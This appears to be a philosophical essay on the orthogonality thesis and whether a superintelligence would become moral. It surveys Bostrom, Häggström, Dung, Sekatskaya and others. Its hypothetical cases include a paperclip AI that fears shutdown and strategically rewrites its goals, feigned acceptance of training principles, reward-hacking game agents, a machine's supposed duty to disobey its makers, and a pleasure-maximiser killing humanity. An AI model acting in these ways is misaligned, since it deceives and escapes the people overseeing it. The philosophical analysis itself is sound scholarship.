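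Bostrom listed several situations in which an agent would have reason to change its final ends anyway:

- Other agents can see its goals, and would trust it more if it had different ones.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never make a difference.

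He added in a footnote that an agent might treat its own decisions as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide. It might then adopt helping them as a final end, because doing so would be evidence that they would do the same for it. But it could get the same result by acting as if it had that end.

Häggström gives an example of an agent changing its ends under pressure. A stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and can read its goals. It threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip machine works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

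In the same way, a machine could reason its way from indifference to concern for people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) imagines a paperclip machine that fears its programmers will switch it off. They would know that it would break any promise to look after them as soon as it was safe, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

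The machine in this story acquires concern as a means to making paperclips, so it needs no moral truths and makes no inference that Hume would have objected to. But it has reason to acquire that concern only if other agents are strong enough to matter to it and can see, at least partly, what its goals are. Gauthier's farmers had a similar problem, since they gained less from being trustworthy when their neighbours were easier to fool. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine far more powerful than anyone else would have no such reason to change, and that the orthogonality thesis fully applies to it. They reject only a strong version of the thesis, on which intelligence and goals can vary freely in every environment.

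They also expect machines that compete with equals for survival to end up with nearly the same goals, because each would give up a little of what it originally wanted to deal better with the others. Those goals needn't be kind. The machine in the story also gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail, to deter blackmailers. People too weak to bargain with such machines would be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

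### What convergence on morality would require

Those who expect a superintelligence to be good usually have something else in mind. They think it would come to care about suffering because it would discover that suffering matters. Häggström thinks three conditions must hold for such a discovery to change what a machine does:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
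3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it must act on it.

If the first condition fails, there is no truth for the machine to discover. If the second fails, the machine may never discover it. If only the third fails, the machine can know the truth without changing its behavior. Häggström gives the example of a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. It may agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but reply that it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments.

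Concern for suffering depends on a fourth condition, that the true morality requires agents to care about suffering. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that it does, but a morality that required only honesty and respect for rights might not require agents to help the burned man.

Häggström calls his conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of them, but thinks it would be unreasonable to rule them out. He also passes on Armstrong's suggestion that there are possibilities between the tall order and the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent reflecting on its goals could settle on almost any goals, while the tall order implies that it could settle on only one set. But there might be several stable sets, some that include concern for others and some that don't. The set an agent settled on would then depend on the goals it started with, and more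 intelligence might only help it get there faster.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of human extinction rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". The warning combines two premises, that a superintelligent machine is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on its own, but that the first is about general intelligence, the kind that people have, only more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense.

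An agent with general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth having. Müller and Cannon point out that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goals, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it could take over the world. AlphaZero, for example, beats everyone at chess but has no information about the world beyond the board.

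Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, as long as the agent has it in a wide enough range of situations. A machine whose goal was to get more paperclips would have to understand people, money and electricity. It would also be able to reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon consider whether a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, might not do so, might never revise them, or might revise them without acting on the change. They reject all four possibilities because people plainly reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on any change, but he thinks it would rarely change them because it would judge each new goal by the old one.

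Müller and Cannon also complain that people are suspiciously selective about the thoughts they attribute to such machines. A Go-playing machine supposedly works out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never that killing all humans would be bad, everything else being equal. Häggström answers that the machine can consider a thought without accepting it. It can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it is clever enough to reject the idea. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the machine will also reject the idea that killing all humans would be bad when the number of wins stays the same.

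This works only if "bad" has no meaning apart from an agent's goals, which moral realists deny, and Häggström says so himself. He seems right that the argument for danger needs only one sense of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon's observation about people is harder to dismiss. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they don't know clearly what they want, not because they are cleverer than a paperclip machine. He compares the machine's single-mindedness to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother for the next dose. But few people would say that an addict who came to want something better had merely become confused.

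### Learning what to want

A machine might also be confused about its ends. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is a vague instruction. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or simulated clips, or clips too small to hold paper, or whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

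It seems impossible for a machine to correct its final goal by reasoning, because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal for a reason, it must be using a further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Häggström used the first half of this dilemma in his answer to Lindenfors.

Petersen replies that people seem to learn final goals all the time. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from working out what to want. Petersen thinks people judge such cases by coherence, meaning how well their goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence can guide reasoning about goals without being another goal.

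He admits that a coherent agent can be cruel, as Gibbard's Caligula shows, so his argument needs more:

1. To be coherent, a machine's plans must fit with the goals of its future selves.
2. A program can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants.
3. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, so the people who designed it are among its predecessors, and it should fit its goals to what they wanted.
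4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so it should try to make everyone's goals cohere with its own.

Petersen thinks someone who does this is already reasoning ethically. At the third step, for instance, the machine would realise that its designers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and would make useful ones.

That is also the weakest step. A machine has a reason to pass its goals on to its successors, because they can carry them out. It has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, since they can't do the same for it. People can learn that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants and still decide not to have children. Someone who doesn't know what they want may treat their parents' wishes as information, and can still set them aside.

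Petersen's argument also doesn't apply to a goal simple enough to program exactly. If engineers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal. In that case, he says, people would still be in serious trouble. He estimated a chance of about 30% that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

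*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) starts from how children learn. Babies have to predict what the people around them will do, and they get better at it by representing what others want and believe instead of assuming that everyone is like themselves. They also learn whom to trust by watching how other people treat one another. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

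Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical features of a situation may therefore be closely tied to learning in general. If the two develop together, removing a mind's ethics might make it worse at solving problems, whereas engineers could remove ethics without harming the rest of the mind if they had added it as a separate part once the mind was finished.

He cites as evidence that psychopaths have trouble with attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. But the usual checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness towards the diagnosis, so this doesn't show that a lack of concern makes anyone think badly. His other evidence is that no known community runs mainly on exploiting people's trust, though he grants that a manipulative person can do very well that way. The communities that work best together rely on such exploitation least. Similarly,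 self-driving cars would learn to drive safely faster if they shared their data than if each used it to gain an advantage over the others.

This kind of cooperation may be necessary for human beings, who each see only a little of the world. A machine with thousands of copies could pool what they all learned without caring about anybody else. Railton also doesn't think a machine would need human feelings. It could model what people want and give their goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. Giving their goals that weight is close to concern, but a machine could model what people want without doing so, as a swindler does with his victims. Railton presents the connection between intelligence and concern only as a possibility.

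### A machine that could teach ethics

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to Railton and to Müller and Cannon that being able to reason morally is different from wanting to act morally. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out. But if its only final end were making paperclips, it would have no motive to act on its moral conclusions, and usually none to revise that end.

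Dung argues that refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent can't have, or learn, certain abilities without certain final ends. He thinks current machine learning gives some reason to doubt that this can be shown. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a rule for giving rewards, and the system learns to do whatever earns them. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles endlessly because that earned points. They pursued a pointless goal with impressive skill, and engineers could have trained much the same skill towards a different goal.

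This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, who need to show that an agent able to revise its goals would actually do so. It is less convincing against Railton. By sensitivity to ethical concerns, he means the capacity to detect ethically relevant features *and respond appropriately*, not just to give correct answers about them. If general learning really did involve that capacity, he would have shown what Dung asks for. Whether it does is an empirical question. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks from just any reward, and whether his point extends to systems trained in other ways.

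Dung also considers an argument based on Häggström's conditions, with judgement internalism as the third. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence could know them, it would judge that it ought to help people in agony. Internalism implies that this judgement would give it at least some motivation to help.

Each of these views has many supporters among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. The survey didn't cover whether moral truths can be known. Even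 if we knew exactly how many philosophers accept all the premises, that wouldn't tell us how likely the premises are to be true.

Dung accepts the premises for the sake of argument, but denies that the conclusion follows. A professor of ethics might give wise advice without ever having felt the slightest inclination to follow it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Internalists usually accept that she could exist, but deny that she is making a real moral judgement when she says "I ought to help". On their view, she may be using "ought" to mean what other people call right, or she may not fully grasp the concept.

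A machine could be like the professor. If it said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". Many internalists also make a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

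### Does this assume that Hume was right?

Dung's first reply depends on the claim that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals. Nagel denied this about people, and a Kantian would deny it about rational agents generally. Dung says only that Railton's and Müller and Cannon's arguments fail if the claim is true, so he doesn't beg the question, but he gives those who agree with Nagel no reason to accept the claim.

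The orthogonality thesis requires only that a superintelligence unmoved by human suffering is possible, and a Kantian or an objectivist can accept that. Korsgaard holds that reasons move people only to the extent that those people are rational, so she could say that a machine that planned brilliantly but ignored the burned man was not fully rational. To show that no such machine could exist, she would have to argue that nobody can plan that well without also responding to other people's reasons, and her argument that reasons are public doesn't show this.

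Dung's reply about internalism is open to a different objection. Suppose moral truths exist and some people know them. If the machine makes no real moral judgements, these people know truths that it doesn't. But an ultra-intelligent agent is supposed to surpass every human in all intellectual activities, including finding out what is true. So it would have to make moral judgements, and would then be moved by them. Dung says that amoralists fail to make moral judgements for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. A realist who thinks that moral knowledge is like other knowledge will see this as the point in dispute.

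Dung can answer that the machine might know every other fact about the man's pain and predict every moral judgement that anyone would make about it. The missing judgement would affect only what the machine wanted, not what it could do, so it could still outwit everyone in the hospital. People who insist that the machine isn't ultra-intelligent without that judgement have made moral motivation part of the definition, much as Pearce made caring part of "full understanding".

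### Paperclips and morphine

Suppose a machine looks after the burned man's ward at night. Its only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and unlocking the morphine cupboard for the nurse would use the electricity it needs to make one more. If it thought people might switch it off for leaving him in pain, it would unlock the cupboard so that it could make more paperclips later, but it knows nobody will ever find out.

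To predict what the nurses will do, the agent has read everything anyone has written about ethics. It concludes that the man's agony is bad and that it ought to unlock the cupboard. By "bad" it means what a moral realist means, or at least it uses the word in all the same ways, rather than meaning "leading to fewer paperclips". The table shows what follows on each view of practical reason.

| | If judgement internalism is false | If judgement internalism is true |
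|---|---|---|
| Humean | It can believe that it ought to help and leave the cupboard locked, without reasoning badly. | If it is unmoved, it hasn't really judged that it ought to help. Reasoning alone can't supply the missing desire. |
| Kantian | If it leaves the cupboard locked, it is irrational, however well it plans. | A real judgement moves it somewhat. If it is unmoved, it hasn't made one, and it is still irrational. |
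| Objectivist | It has a reason to help, knows that it does, and may ignore it. | A real judgement moves it somewhat, but perhaps less than one more paperclip does. |

The machine is only very good at getting paperclips, and this intelligence does not guarantee that the cupboard will open in any of the six cases. If the machine were perfectly rational, a Kantian would say that the cupboard must open, and so would an objectivist who thinks it is irrational to ignore a strong enough reason.

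Even in the right-hand column, the machine may not be moved enough to help. Suppose the man's agony over the night amounts to 10 units of suffering, and let *w* be the number of paperclips the machine would give up to prevent one unit. It will give up one paperclip to unlock the cupboard only if 10*w* is more than 1, so *w* must be greater than 0.1. Judgement internalism guarantees only that *w* is greater than zero. If *w* is 0.05, the machine isn't indifferent to his agony, but it still leaves the cupboard locked. If helping him meant giving up a million paperclips, *w* would have to be greater than 100,000. Häggström's third condition, that the machine must act on what it knows, is therefore much stronger than judgement internalism.

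If moral knowledge can change what an agent wants, the machine might have suspected, before it read any ethics, that moral conviction would lead it to make fewer paperclips. It would then have had a reason to avoid studying ethics. But this wouldn't always protect its goal. It had to learn what nurses think is right in order to predict them, and it might not have known beforehand that the arguments would change what it wanted.

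### Choosing to be good

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) thinks a machine might do what morality requires without being compelled to. She compares moral truths, if there are any, with mathematical ones. A correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it, so she sees a decent chance that machines and people would come to agree about morality too. But she holds that recognising an obligation is different from being forced to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, as Frege noted, and she thinks it makes sense to blame them only because they can.

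Her position therefore lacks both Häggström's third condition and the guarantee that came with it. She nevertheless concludes that a machine that was a free agent would depart from human values only where those values were mistaken. That doesn't follow, because a free agent can see what it ought to do and not do it, as she has just said.

Sekatskaya also asks why a machine that could rewrite itself would keep any concern it had for people. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies. Nearly everyone would refuse it because they care about babies now, just as they would refuse the pill that made them want only titanium cubes. Likewise, a machine that wholeheartedly cared about people would not rewrite itself to stop caring.

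This seems right, but it is an instance of Bostrom's goal-content integrity, which protects indifference as well as concern. A machine that cared only about paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it compassionate. The example shows how concern could last, but not how the machine would acquire it. Sekatskaya suggests that it might absorb concern from human writing, or develop it among agents who need one another. In the first case it would have learned concern from people, and in the second its concern would depend, at least at first, on needing other agents.

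She doubts that developers can instil concern by training a machine to follow written principles, as Anthropic does with what it calls a constitution. She argues that because its makers back these principles with the threat of altering it, a machine able to respond to reasons would treat them as outside constraints and only pretend to accept them. That may happen, but it needn't. Parents also use rewards and punishments to teach values before a child can assess them, and many children grow up to hold those values sincerely.

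A machine that discovered the true morality might not be what its makers wanted. Sekatskaya points out that if it found their values mistaken, it would have a duty to disobey them. Häggström recalls a more alarming possibility from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality were to produce as much pleasure as possible, a machine that had to act on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so the machine would kill everyone, ending the burned man's pain by killing him rather than by treating him. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and converting almost everything else, but that compromise requires people who can still choose the machine's values, because a machine that had to maximise pleasure would have no reason to spare the galaxy.
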